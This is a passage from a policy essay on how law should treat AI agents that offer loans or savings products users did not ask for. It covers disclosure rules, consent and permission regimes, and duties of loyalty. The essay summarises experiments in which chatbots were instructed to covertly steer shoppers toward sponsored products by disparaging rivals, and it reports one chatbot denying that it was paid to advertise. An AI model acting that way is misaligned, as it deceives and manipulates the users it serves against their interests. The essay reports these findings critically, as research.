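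However, the opt-out works poorly for agents. It covers only lists from the credit bureaus, and the FTC warns that people may still hear from lenders that use other sources and from companies they already deal with. An agent that spots the $180 shortfall in a linked bank account has not used a bureau's list, so a worker who opted out years ago could still get the offer. The duty to include an opt-out notice also applies only to written offers, so it does not cover offers that an assistant speaks aloud. To give people the same control over agents, lawmakers would have to extend the register to offers based on bank data and require operators to check it.

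### The limits on mortgage trigger leads

Congress recently restricted trigger leads, the form of prescreening that most resembles an agent's offer. When someone applies for a mortgage, the lender requests their credit report from a credit bureau. Until this year, the bureau could sell notice of that request to competing lenders. An applicant could receive dozens of calls and texts within a day or so, often from companies they had never heard of.

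The *Homebuyers Privacy Protection Act* (2025), in force since March 2026, lets a bureau pass on such a lead only for a firm offer, and only to certain buyers:

- a company that certifies it has the consumer's authorisation;
- the lender that made the consumer's current mortgage, or the company that services it;
- a bank or credit union where the consumer holds an account.

Few members of Congress seem to have objected to the bill. The House Financial Services Committee approved it unanimously and 42 state attorneys general supported it, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *The Homebuyers Privacy Protection Act Becomes Law* (2025). Consumer Finance Monitor's *Trump Signs Trigger Leads Bill* (2025) quoted French Hill, the committee's chairman, as saying the law would protect homebuyers' information while "encouraging competition and choice". The rules on who may still buy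 leads make that doubtful, because the exceptions favor companies that already have the customer, while a new lender with a cheaper mortgage needs permission first. National Mortgage Professional's *Trigger Lead Restrictions Begin As Homebuyers Privacy Protection Act Takes Effect* (2026) described the change as ending unwanted calls and texts, which also overstates its effect, since the applicant's own bank can still buy the lead and call.

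The Homebuyers Privacy Protection Act is a setback for supporters of disclosure, because Congress considered well-timed, unrequested offers and decided that notice and an opt-out were not enough. Supporters can reply that Congress left the rest of prescreening alone. According to Mondaq's *The Homebuyers Privacy Protection Act*, the Act does not appear to apply when people seek credit other than mortgages, so it would not affect an offer to the worker.

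The Act also would not stop an agent from offering a mortgage if the agent learned of the application by reading the user's email. It restricts what credit bureaus may pass on, and an agent with access to an inbox does not need the bureaus' information. Congress showed some interest in newer channels when it asked its auditors, the Government Accountability Office, to report by September 2026 on the value of trigger leads that people receive by text message.

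### Cost disclosures in a chat message

The Truth in Lending Act's advertising rules apply to commercial messages that promote credit in any medium, which should include a chat. The rules require further disclosures when a message uses certain "trigger terms". An agent that writes "a short-term loan would cover the gap" has used none and need not add anything. If it writes "you can borrow $180 for $27", it has stated a finance charge, which is a trigger term, so the message must also give the repayment terms and the APR. The worker would then learn that $207 is due in 14 days and that the rate is 391%.

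An operator has two arguments for avoiding this. First, the official commentary excludes direct personal contacts, such as a cost estimate for an individual customer, and an agent's message is certainly individual. But the commentary's examples suggest a customer who is already discussing a loan, so the exclusion fits an unprompted offer poorly. Second, the Act protects the owner of a medium from civil liability for the advertisements it carries. This protection covers a newspaper, and perhaps an operator that displays a lender's finished ad below an answer, but it is much harder to apply to an operator whose own model writes the ad.

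The lender must disclose the full cost before the worker signs. The benefits of such disclosures depend on people using them. The Federal Reserve Board has written that disclosures can lead to informed borrowing and stronger competition if consumers look at them frequently and find them useful. The case for disclosing that an agent is selling something similarly depends on people noticing the sales pitch and giving it less weight.

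### An experiment with sponsored books

For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro ran two experiments in January and February 2026 with 2,012 American eBook readers. They registered their predictions in advance. Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real titles and chose one to receive afterwards. Software randomly designated a fifth of the books shown as sponsored, so someone who ignored sponsorship would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

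Participants used one of five versions of the shop. The first was an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The second was a chatbot that listed the sponsored book first but used the catalogue's own descriptions. In the third, the researchers instructed the chatbot to steer people strongly towards sponsored books without disclosing it. In the fourth, the chatbot had nearly the same instructions, but participants were warned that it would promote some products, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label. In the fifth, the chatbot had to persuade people without arousing suspicion. Each chatbot ran on one of five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

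| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Composite detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Covertly persuasive chatbot | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

The composite score reflects both whether participants noticed bias and whether they identified it correctly. Participants named the books they thought the system had favored, and their score was the share of those books that were actually sponsored. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero. Among the few people who noticed bias in the persuasive chatbot, average accuracy was 80%. The chatbot's composite score was low, at 17.9%, mostly because nearly four in five participants noticed nothing.

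The share of participants choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with labels, a smaller difference than a supporter of disclosure would hope for. The difference was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 4. The persuasive chatbot had raised that share by 38.8 points over the search page, so even a 15-point fall would have left more than half of the increase. The labelled and unlabelled versions ran about two weeks apart, in separate experiments, so the two groups may have differed slightly in other ways.

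The 35.1% detection score for the labelled version doesn't show that two-thirds of people overlooked the labels. The survey asked whether participants had noticed "bias" in the recommendations, and someone who had seen the labels might reasonably have answered no because they didn't consider an open advertisement biased. Salvi and colleagues suspect that many people noticed a book's status without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments.

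Those arguments were often about the other books. The persuasive chatbot added caveats or discouraging remarks to unsponsored titles 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and its descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Demonstrably false praise was rare. Of the eleven tactics the researchers coded, discouraging remarks about rival books were most strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored book, although the experiment didn't vary the tactics separately and so can't show that they caused the choice. Labeling the sponsored book doesn't correct what a chatbot writes about its rivals. In the worker's case, an agent paid by the payday lender could mention that the credit union "may take a day or two and might turn you down". This might be true, and no rule on credit advertising would require the agent to add that the credit union's loan costs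 $25 less.

Supporters of disclosure can take some comfort from what participants did next, when the researchers let them swap their book for $1. More than 60% took the money in every version of the shop, but people who had used the persuasive chatbot kept their book about as often as everyone else. After participants learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasive version, compared with 1.2 points for the search page. Most of those who had kept their book at first still kept it. But every book had come up in response to the participant's own request, so a sponsored one was probably about as suitable as the others, whereas two loans that cover the same shortfall can differ in cost by a factor of more than ten.

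### An earlier test of chatbot ads

An earlier experiment had found that people miss advertising inside a chatbot's answers. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 that worked relevant brands into its replies. Their 179 participants used it for everyday tasks such as planning meals and drafting cover letters. Some saw no ads, some saw unlabelled ads, and some saw ads with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the reply.

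About half of those who had the link said afterwards that they hadn't noticed it, and only four clicked on it. Most people in the groups with ads noticed products or brands, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. A few mistook the advertising links for references, which made the chatbot seem more trustworthy. Participants rated the GPT-4o version with hidden ads as more credible and helpful than the version without ads. Each combination of model and ad type had only about 30 participants, so the finding that people overlooked the link is more reliable than the exact ratings.

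Participants who had the label trusted the chatbot less and were less inclined to follow its suggestions. Hardly anyone clicked the link, but about 18 people asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop including them. One reported asking whether it was being paid to advertise and being told no. GPT-4o usually dropped the ads when people complained, but GPT-3.5 struggled to. An opt-out for agents should therefore work when someone types "stop offering me loans", and the operator should enforce it in software outside the model, so that it doesn't depend on how well the model follows the request.

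### From books to loans

Neither experiment sold credit, and Salvi and colleagues list financial products among the cases they leave open. The choice of a book ended with a click, but a borrower still sees a statement of the fee and the APR before taking the loan. Prices are also easier to compare than novels, so someone who sees $27 next to $2 can tell which is cheaper without relying on the agent's judgment. American federal law has no general equivalent of the EU's 14-day right to withdraw, and gives a comparable right mainly for certain loans secured on a home. If the worker regretted the loan, they would therefore have to rely on state law or the lender's own terms.

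Other differences suggest that the book experiments understate how easily a chatbot could steer borrowers. Participants had no urgent bill to pay, and the chatbot had no access to their bank accounts. Its models are also nearly a year old, and stronger ones have since replaced them. On the other hand, participants may have resisted less than borrowers would, because a poor choice of book mattered little. The experiments also measured only steering between products, since participants had already come to choose a book. They can't show how many people a pitch would persuade to borrow when they would otherwise have waited.

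Suppose the results did carry over and 100 workers each had to choose between five loans. The sponsored loan costs $25 more than each of the others. By a rough calculation, about 22 workers would take it with a search page and about 61 with a persuasive agent, so the group would pay roughly $970 more in total with the agent. Labels would reduce that extra cost to about $830.

### Better labels and plainer offers

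Supporters of disclosure reply that the experiments tested only two labels, both borrowed from search pages and online shops. A more useful notice might state who is paying and what the cheapest alternative costs, in the same sentence as the offer. A table of every available loan by total cost might also work better than a badge. Tang and colleagues modeled their design on existing ones and did not try to find the best, so their results do not rule out a more effective form of disclosure.

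The neutral chatbot provides better evidence for allowing offers. It put the sponsored book first, yet people chose sponsored books only 4.4 percentage points more often than on the search page, a difference that was not statistically significant. The large effect appeared when the researchers let the model argue for the product. This suggests regulating the wording of an offer as well as its label. An agent could present every loan in a fixed form that states the amount, fee, repayment date and total cost in the same words for each lender, without letting the model praise one loan or disparage another.

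Qiu and Mei found that the major assistants already keep paid ads visibly separate from their answers, which achieves something similar. But when an agent contacts the worker about a shortfall and proposes a loan, the proposal is the whole message, so there is no answer to separate it from. A fixed form of disclosure would have to identify the proposal as promotion, as a border does for an ad.

This rule would be stricter than the one American lenders now follow for mail, and harder to enforce. An inspector can check for a label by looking at the screen, but would need to see the operator's instructions and compare how the agent describes paying and non-paying lenders to check that the model has not slanted its descriptions. Salvi and colleagues recommend such audits, along with separating recommendations from commercial aims and limiting the persuasive techniques a shopping agent may use.

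### The worker's loan under a disclosure rule

With disclosures modelled on current American law, the agent could write to the worker on the evening of the 14th: "Sponsored: borrow $180 tonight for $27. Repay $207 in 14 days. APR 391%." A link below the message would let the worker turn off loan offers. Every statement is true, and the worker can see that somebody paid for the message. But the message doesn't mention the credit union or the possibility of moving the electricity bill. It also omits the $162 total for six fees, because the disclosures cover only the single 14-day loan being advertised.

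Competition may not fill the first of those gaps, because the credit union is free to make an offer too but would struggle to pay for one. It earns about $2 in interest on the whole loan, so it would lose money if it spent more than that to reach the worker. The payday lender earns at least $27, and far more if the worker keeps renewing. If the operator sells the slot to the highest bidder, the payday lender will usually win it. An auction that also weighs relevance, as OpenAI's does, reduces the payday lender's advantage only if relevance takes account of what the borrower will pay.

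An operator that lists every lender it knows of, whether or not the lender pays it, would send the worker a much better message. The fixed form would show the $2 option above the $27 one, and the worker could apply to the credit union that evening. Supporters have this result in mind, but it comes from the duty to list every lender, which ordinary disclosure law does not impose.

The case for allowing unrequested offers is much stronger for the $3,000 in savings. A rival bank can afford to advertise its 4% account because it expects to earn money on the deposit for years. A saver who regrets the move can usually transfer the money back. An unrequested offer from a competitor may be the only way the worker hears of the better rate, so the opt-out should let people refuse loans without refusing savings accounts.

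## The case for requiring the user's permission first

Under a permission rule, unlike an opt-out, every product starts switched off, and the agent may mention one only after the user has switched it on. Supporters want the user to decide because people differ in ways that a single law cannot account for. The worker who keeps going back to the payday lender would benefit from hearing about the credit union, while David Harris, the gambler whose bank invited him to raise his card limit, would have been better off not hearing about credit at all. A permission rule lets each of them choose which products the agent may mention.

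Many people never open a settings page, so a rule's effect depends heavily on how it treats those who express no view. Suppose that of every 100 users, 10 would switch loan offers on, 10 would switch them off, and 80 would leave the setting alone. An opt-out rule would let the agent offer loans to 90 of them, and a permission rule to 10. Whoever picked the default would have decided for the other 80. Supporters of a permission rule think silence should mean no, at least for credit, because an unwanted debt is harder to undo than a missed offer. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, would apply the same default more widely. *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), its paper on the subject, asks the EU to make businesses switch off all personalisation of offers by default.

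Britain had a similar argument over credit cards. Under the FCA's *Proposed Package of Remedies* (2017), new customers would choose whether an issuer needed their express consent for each unrequested limit increase, and existing customers would get an easy way to accept or decline. The charity Citizens Advice objected in *Voluntary agreement with credit card companies still leaves people vulnerable* that existing customers would still have to opt out.

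### Australia's rule against hawking

Australia has an unusually detailed law on what counts as permission to sell. Since October 5, 2021, it has been an offence to offer a consumer a financial product during, or because of, unsolicited real-time contact. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC, 2021) justified the rule partly by citing its review of unsolicited phone calls selling life insurance, in which 40% of consumers felt pressured to buy.

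Under section 992A of Australia's *Corporations Act 2001* (AustLII, 2001), contact is unsolicited unless the consumer agreed to it beforehand. Consent must be positive, voluntary and clear enough that a reasonable person would have understood it as consent. It normally lasts six weeks, and the consumer can withdraw it at any time and in any form, even orally after agreeing in writing. The product must also be "reasonably within the scope" of what the consumer agreed to discuss.

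*ASIC publishes updated guidance on hawking reforms* (Wang, McCarthy and Soljo, 2021) describes how ASIC applies these tests. A customer rings a bank about term deposits, and at the end of the call the salesperson asks to ring back tomorrow about pensions. Even if the customer says yes, ASIC does not regard the consent as voluntary, because the seller elicited it. Another customer asks about a credit card for a holiday and says they would also like travel insurance. The bank may then quote for the insurance, because the customer brought it up.

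ASIC counts chatbots as real-time contact. It does not count pop-up advertisements unless they open a chat, because nobody expects an immediate reply to an advertisement. An agent that writes "Borrow $180 tonight?" above a reply box looks more like a chat than an advertisement. If the agent sent the same words by email, the law might not apply, so an operator could avoid the consent tests by switching to email.

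The law also doesn't cover either product in the running example. The Corporations Act's definition of a financial product generally leaves out consumer credit. The Consumer Action Law Centre, an advocacy group, has asked the government to extend the ban on unsolicited selling to credit products. Basic banking products, which would normally include a savings account, are exempt, according to Banking Day's *Basic banking products exempt hawking prohibition*. The consent tests are therefore more useful as a model for agents than as a rule that already binds them.

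Banks dislike the model. The Australian Banking Association (2021) complained that the guidance did not adequately consider how staff talk to customers, because staff often have to learn what a person needs before they can explain which products exist. The complaint is weaker for an agent, which can read two years of transactions before it starts a conversation.

### From consent to a request in India

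India's central bank has tightened its rules on when digital lenders can raise a borrower's credit limit. Its 2022 rules prohibited increases without the customer's explicit consent, as reported in Business Standard's *RBI tightens digital lending norms to prevent charging of exorbitant rates*. The Reserve Bank of India (2025) issued new Digital Lending Directions on May 8, 2025. According to the law firm AZB & Partners (2025), these replaced explicit consent with an explicit request from the borrower, which the lender must properly evaluate.

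A lender can obtain consent by asking "Shall we double your limit?" and waiting for a yes, whereas a request, on the natural reading, has to start with the borrower. The distinction is easy to lose in practice, and Mondaq's *RBI notifies Reserve Bank of India Digital Lending Directions 2025* still summarises the rule as one about consent. On either reading, the rule governs the increase itself, which is step four on the scale, and does not let borrowers control which products a lender mentions.

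### European rules on marketing and agreement

The EU's ePrivacy Directive generally requires a company to get a person's consent before sending them marketing by electronic mail. The main exception, known as the soft opt-in, lets a company market its own similar products to customers whose addresses it obtained during a sale, as long as every message offers an easy way to opt out.

In November 2025 the EU's Court of Justice read "sale" broadly. Taylor Wessing's *European Court of Justice backs the Advocate General* (2025) explains that a free account can qualify when the price of a paid subscription covers its cost. A company that meets the conditions needs no separate consent under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, according to Matheson's *CJEU clarifies direct marketing rules under ePrivacy Directive*. An assistant with free and paid plans fits the court's reading rather well, so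 its operator could probably email free users about the paid plan without consent. The operator would still need consent to email them about another company's payday loan, because the loan is not its own similar product. It is less clear whether a message inside the assistant's own chat window counts as electronic mail.

When a company needs consent, the GDPR requires that consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the company has to prove that it was. A 2026 Court of Appeal judgment on Open Court Data confirms that English e-marketing rules use the same definition.

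Article 15 of the EU's consumer credit directive uses almost the same words about loans. It requires a "clear affirmative act" from the consumer, including for extras such as insurance, and rules out pre-ticked boxes (Council of the European Union, 2023). Under Recital 49, silence and inactivity do not count as agreement either.

Article 13 imposes a much lighter duty: to disclose that a personalised offer is based on automated processing. For personalised prices, Recital 46 extends this duty to data the company has inferred, such as a guess that someone is about to run short of money. EU rules treat a user's silence as refusing a loan, but they still let an intermediary's agent propose one to cover the $180 gap, and Article 13 does not require the agent to ask first.

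### "Keep me from running short"

A standing permission is advance consent for an agent to raise certain products, or act on them, later. People often express such permissions as goals. Suppose the worker links a bank account on the 1st, types "keep me from running short" and closes the app. On the 14th, the agent proposes the $180 payday loan. The operator can argue that the worker asked for the loan, because borrowing is one way to achieve the outcome they requested.

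But the loan works for only two weeks. On the 28th, the lender takes $207 out of the worker's pay, which makes another shortage more likely. The worker's instruction had no end date, so it still applies after the 28th, and a payday loan is a poor way to carry it out.

The Australian scope test also supports asking permission first. ASIC would let a mortgage broker bring up buildings insurance with someone arranging a home loan, because the loan's terms require it and the customer would expect the offer. Covering a $180 gap does not require a loan in that sense, since the worker might delay a bill or draw on savings. The argument is weaker if the worker has no savings and can't delay the bill, because they might then reasonably expect the agent to mention borrowing.

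The agent could avoid most of the difficulty by asking "Does that include borrowing?" on the 1st, when there is no deadline. Wang and colleagues write that ASIC allows sellers to clarify a vague consent but not to use the clarification to widen it. One neutral question therefore seems acceptable, but asking again every few days until the worker says yes would not be.

If the agent takes out the loan itself, the operator's case is much weaker. Article 17 requires both a prior request and explicit agreement. Even if the instruction counted as the request, the worker could not have agreed on the 1st to a $27 fee that no lender had yet quoted.

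### When the agent's signature binds the user

American contract law is more favorable to the lender. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act also allows electronic agents to form contracts, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Neither statute specifies when a vague instruction is enough to make the action attributable to that person.

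Courts would probably borrow from the law on human agents. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, does not treat a computer program as an agent in the legal sense, but as a tool of the person using it. Its tests still show what the worker and the lender would argue about:

- Actual authority depends on what the worker's words and settings conveyed. "Keep me from running short" is weak evidence of authority to borrow, while "take out a loan if you have to" is strong evidence.
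- Apparent authority depends on what the lender could reasonably believe because of something the worker did. If the worker gave the agent their login and identity documents, the lender may say that it had no reason to doubt the application. It could win on this ground even if the worker never wanted a loan.
- Ratification is approval after the event. A worker who finds the $180, knows where it came from and spends it has probably accepted the loan. If the agent paid the electricity bill with the money before the worker saw it, the lender would find ratification harder to show.

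Even if a court found no contract, the worker would probably have to return the $180, but might not owe the fee. The EU's rules on inertia selling give European consumers some further protection, since under them people don't have to pay for things they never ordered. According to Mondaq's *Distance marketing reforms finalised*, the EU has extended these rules to financial services sold at a distance.

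These questions may soon stop being hypothetical. In March 2026, Banco Santander announced the first live payment by an AI agent within a regulated banking framework, according to *Agentic AI Use May Trigger Existing Consumer Finance Laws* (Dhaliwal, Gatto and Shah, 2026). An agent that takes out a loan could do more harm than one that makes a payment, because a loan commits wages the user has not yet earned, while a payment is normally limited by the user's balance.

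### How wide a permission should be

The broadest permission is something like "do whatever you think best with my money". The user makes only one decision, and the agent can act on opportunities the user did not foresee. But this permission gives the agent almost no guidance on borrowing, and the operator could interpret that omission in its own favor.

A permission limited by product and amount is more informative, but a cap on total cost works better than a cap on loan size. Permission to propose loans of up to $200 would allow the payday loan and a renewal every two weeks, which over a year would cost 26 fees, or $702, without the debt ever exceeding the limit. With a $10 cap on total cost, the agent could propose the credit union's loan at $2 but not the payday lender's at $27. An interest-free BNPL plan would also qualify, unless the cap counts likely late fees.

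The third option is to ask the user for confirmation each time. This works well for taking out a loan, because the worker can read the terms by then. It is circular for offers, because an agent that asks "May I show you a loan that would cover this?" has already raised the loan, at the moment when the worker is most likely to say yes. The sensible combination is to require standing permission for the products the agent may raise, and a new confirmation before it commits the user to any debt.

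### A specimen permission

The worker's permission might read as follows, with the reason for each clause after it:

1. "You may suggest savings accounts, at most once a month. Show me what I earn now and what I would earn." The agent can point out the 4% account, but it can't nag, and it can't present a trivial gain as a large one.
2. "Mention loans, cards, overdrafts and pay-later plans only when I ask to borrow. A question about a bill or a refund is not a request to borrow." This stops the agent from treating a question about an early tax refund, like the one in Intuit's example, as an opening for credit.
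3. "Warn me if I am going to run short. Give me the amount, the date and any way to cover it without borrowing." Without this clause, a cautious agent might read clause 2 as a reason to say nothing. The list of contents stops the warning from turning into a sales pitch.
4. "For 24 hours after my bank declines a payment, suggest no financial product. If I ask about borrowing in that time, answer me, but do not apply." This prevents the operator from using a failed payment as the trigger for an offer, and it stops the worker from signing in a panic.
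5. "Never accept credit terms for me. I will confirm each loan myself after I have seen the total cost." This keeps the agent away from step four.
6. "This permission ends after six weeks. I can narrow it at once, in any words. If I widen it, wait a day before you act on the change." The worker can't forget about a permission that has already lapsed, and can't cancel clause 4 on the evening when it matters most.

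The delay in clause 6 has a precedent in British online gambling, where a customer can lower a deposit limit immediately but has to wait at least 24 hours to raise it.

As with an opt-out, operators would need to enforce the clauses outside the model. They should also show clause 5 to any lender the agent contacts, because a lender that has read it can hardly claim that the agent appeared to have authority to borrow.

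The worker could also add an exception: "If I am about to take a payday loan, show me any cheaper one you know of." A full ban on unrequested offers would not allow this. But a worker who doesn't expect a cheaper loan to exist has little reason to think of this clause, so the operator would have to list it as an option. None of the clauses determines whether the agent advises in good faith once the worker has asked to borrow.

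### Permission that people do not remember giving

Australia's abandoned rule requiring consent for credit card limit offers shows how a permission requirement can fail. The Australian Treasury (2016) found in its consultation paper on card reform that consumers were often unaware they had consented, because of how issuers asked for permission during the card application. Some issuers also made unsolicited offers by phone or through online banking, which the rule did not cover.

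*Credit Cards* (2016), by Consumer Action Law Centre and Financial Rights Legal Centre, describes another workaround seen by financial counsellors, in which text messages asked customers whether they wanted written offers of a higher limit. The two groups thought anyone who wanted more credit could simply apply for it. The government largely agreed, and the Australian Treasury's *Explanatory Statement* (2018) lists the removal of the "informed consent exemption" among that year's reforms.

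This episode is strong evidence against permission as companies usually collect it, but weaker evidence against the stricter kind. Three years later, Australia made consent central to its hawking law, but this time consent expires and companies may not elicit it. ASIC's guidance also rejects consent that a company obtains hastily, such as through the terms of a competition. Under similar rules, ticking a box while signing up for an assistant would probably not count as consent.

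If the agent may never ask for consent, only users who go looking for the settings will hear about the 4% account. A reasonable compromise is a menu that appears once, separately from sign-up, with every product switched off by default and "no" as easy to choose as "yes". The operator should not be allowed to show it just after a payment has failed.

### Too many questions

People stop reading consent requests when they see too many. Schermer, Custers and van der Hof argued in 2014 that stronger legal protection may lead to weaker consent, in an article cited by *DMA's Consent Moment and its Relationship with the GDPR*. An agent that asked for separate permission for each of eight products, and renewed each permission every six weeks, would make about 70 requests a year. A single menu covering all eight would cut that to about nine, and letting permissions lapse without asking for renewal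 would cut it further. A lapse does little harm with credit, since users can always ask for it, but a saver might miss a better account.

Fatigue is a greater danger for confirmations. A user who has approved a costume order, a refund request and a grocery delivery may approve a loan just as quickly. The confirmation for credit should therefore look different and take slightly more effort, for example by asking the user to type the total they will owe.

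### Calm on the 1st, desperate on the 14th

Someone may grant permission while calm and not receive an offer until they are desperate. The Australian Treasury noted that many people applying for a credit card wrongly expect to clear the balance every month, and so ignore the interest rate. A worker who switches on loan offers could be just as optimistic about how they will use those offers. The people most likely to switch on loan offers may also be those who already expect to need money.

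Supporters rely on safeguards that include an expiry date and easy withdrawal. An expiry date limits how long an optimistic decision to allow offers lasts, although a six-week permission still covers about three fortnightly paydays. Easy withdrawal helps people who notice that the offers are harming them, but people are unlikely to turn the offers off on a day when they are short of money.

The remaining safeguard is time to reconsider, either before or after taking the loan. Mondaq's summary of the Indian directions describes a cooling-off period of at least one day, during which a borrower can exit a digital loan with no penalty beyond a disclosed processing fee. EU law gives borrowers 14 days to withdraw, and Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* reports that recent changes to consumer law require a withdrawal button for distance contracts. To use either right, the worker must still have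 the $180 to return.

A wait before the money arrives would protect the worker better. EU law does not require one. In *A Third Directive on Consumer Credit*, Arroyo Amayuelas observes that the Directive does not restrict how fast credit is granted, though member states may keep or extend cooling-off periods. But a wait can be expensive, for example if a worker needs $180 tonight to get their car back for tomorrow's shift. A warning on the 1st removes most of that cost, because the worker then has almost two weeks to move the bill or ask about the credit union, and can wait a day for a loan without missing the payment.

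## The case for holding the agent to a duty of loyalty

A ban or a permission rule no longer restricts the agent once the worker says "help me borrow". An operator that takes money from the payday lender can then show the $27 loan and leave out the credit union's $2 loan, provided it says nothing false. Supporters of a duty of loyalty want the law to cover this part of the conversation too, by requiring the operator to put the user's interest before its own and any sponsor's. They care much less about who speaks first, because an agent that interrupts to mention the $2 loan has helped the worker, while one that waits for a question can still answer it badly.

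*Designing Loyalty* (2026), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, proposes a duty of loyalty for companies that build or deploy consumer agents, particularly in fields such as finance and healthcare. It notes that no rule or standard procedure requires these companies to disclose their conflicts of interest. *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, from the Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against corporate concentration, would apply the traditional duties of human agents to AI agents that do the same work.

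### What a human adviser owes

The strictest form of loyalty is a fiduciary duty, which the law imposes on people who have undertaken to act for someone else, such as trustees and lawyers. For a financial adviser, it comes to roughly three requirements:

- **No undisclosed conflict.** An adviser who takes money from the payday lender must give it up, or tell the worker and get their informed consent.
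- **Suitability.** The product must fit the client's finances and needs. The payday loan might suit a worker who can spare $207 on payday, but not one who can't.
- **Best interest.** The adviser must compare the reasonable alternatives and recommend what serves the client best. The payday loan fails here even for a worker who would repay on time, if the credit union would lend the same $180 for $2.

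A duty of loyalty demands far more than a rule against deception. An honest salesperson can say "Borrow $180 for $27" and stop there, because the offer is true, but a loyal adviser who knows that a credit union would lend the money for less has to say so. An adviser who looks after someone's savings also breaks the duty, without telling a lie, by keeping quiet about a 4% account because another bank pays for the silence.

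In the United States, investment advisers owe a fiduciary duty under a 1940 statute. Since 2020, stockbrokers have had to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend securities. Neither rule covers a payday loan or an ordinary savings account. Someone who recommends a bond fund to the worker therefore owes them a stricter duty than someone who recommends a payday loan at 391%.

### Why lenders and brokers usually owe less

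Courts generally treat a lender and a borrower as parties bargaining at arm's length, each looking after their own interests. Brokers are a harder case because they often present themselves as helping the customer.

In August 2025, the UK Supreme Court considered whether car dealers owed a fiduciary duty to customers who borrowed through them, in three cases where the dealers took commission from the lenders. The Court held that they did not, because they were plainly trying to sell cars and had never undertaken to put their own interests aside. One customer, Marcus Johnson, still won under a separate law on unfair credit relationships. His lender had paid the dealer about £1,650, or 55% of the total charge for credit, and the paperwork hid the close tie between the two companies.

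An AI agent looks more like a fiduciary than a car dealer does. It may have access to two years of a person's transactions, and companies such as OpenAI advertise their agents as helpers. But an operator can write terms of use that deny any promise to act in the user's interest. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA expects AI providers to give clear disclaimers about the limits of their models' financial advice. These disclaimers would warn users, but they would also help an operator argue that it never promised loyalty.

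Supporters would therefore write the duty into statute instead of leaving courts to infer it from slogans and small print. Australia has done this for mortgage brokers. Since January 2021, they have had to act in the consumer's best interests and put those interests first when there is a conflict, although lenders may still pay them commission.

### The Consumer Duty and the EU rule on advice

Britain's Consumer Duty requires more than honesty but less than loyalty. Since July 2023, FCA-authorised firms have had to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives. According to the FCA's guidance, the Duty does not create a fiduciary relationship where none would otherwise exist.

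If a payday lender's agent had seen a customer renew a loan five times last year, the lender could hardly call another five renewals unforeseeable. The Duty would probably require the lender to withhold or change the offer. But the lender would not have to mention the credit union, because the Duty governs how it designs, prices and sells its own products. Customers also can't sue for a breach of the Duty itself, though they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

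Compliance becomes harder to prove as agents do more on their own. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance requested by the FCA's board, found that the Duty applies straightforwardly where AI supports a human decision. When an agent makes thousands of small decisions over time, the customer is less certain to understand them, and losses may build up before the customer notices.

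Article 16 of the EU's consumer credit directive comes closer to a duty of loyalty. It applies when a lender or credit intermediary gives a consumer a personal recommendation as a service separate from lending or broking. The adviser must gather information about the consumer's finances and aims, consider enough of the loans in its product range, recommend something suitable and act in the consumer's best interests. It must also tell the consumer whether it considered only its own products.

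This leaves a payday lender two ways to avoid recommending the credit union. It can advise from its own range, as long as it says so and the loan is suitable. Or it can say that its agent presents loans and does not advise on them, although it must tell the consumer whether it is giving advice. The second argument would be hard to defend if the agent wrote "this is the best way to cover your gap". The article also does not bind an operator that lenders don't pay.

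### When an assistant needs a licence

The Consumer Duty applies only to authorised firms, so a British user's protection depends on whether the assistant's operator needs a licence. UK law licenses activities, whatever kind of company carries them out. Suppose a technology company launches an assistant and the worker lives in Britain:

1. The assistant reads the worker's bank account. The company needs authorisation or registration to provide account information, or a partner that has it. Nothing at this stage concerns credit.
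2. It mentions that a short-term loan would cover the gap. This names no lender and is probably just information.
3. It recommends a particular lender's loan. A message that invites or induces someone to borrow is a financial promotion, and a company without authorisation generally needs an authorised firm to approve the wording. There is an exemption for companies that merely transmit other people's material, but a model that writes its own pitch doesn't fit it.
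4. It presents a pre-approved loan or prepares the application. This looks like credit broking, which includes introducing people to lenders, presenting or offering a credit agreement, and helping someone with the preparatory work.
5. It tells the worker how to get out of an existing payday loan. This can be debt counselling, which also needs authorisation.

The definition of credit broking can cover an agent's offer to a worker who never mentioned borrowing. The part about introductions may not apply, because it refers to a person who "wishes" to enter a credit agreement, but the part about presenting or offering an agreement has no such condition.

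Advice has a narrower meaning in law than in ordinary speech. Recommending one unsecured loan or savings account over another is not in itself regulated advice, and a newer permission called targeted support covers only pensions and investments. Debt counselling is the exception that affects the worker. Awkwardly, this means an unlicensed assistant could face less legal risk chatting about loans in general than helping someone on a fifth loan renewal move to the credit union.

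The company must also be acting "by way of business", which Mills explains as acting continuously and for commercial purposes. An operator that collects a fee for each loan clearly meets this test, but it is less clear whether one that sells subscriptions and earns nothing from lenders does. Mills wants the FCA to examine how the test applies to general-purpose tools.

### What British regulators said in autumn 2026

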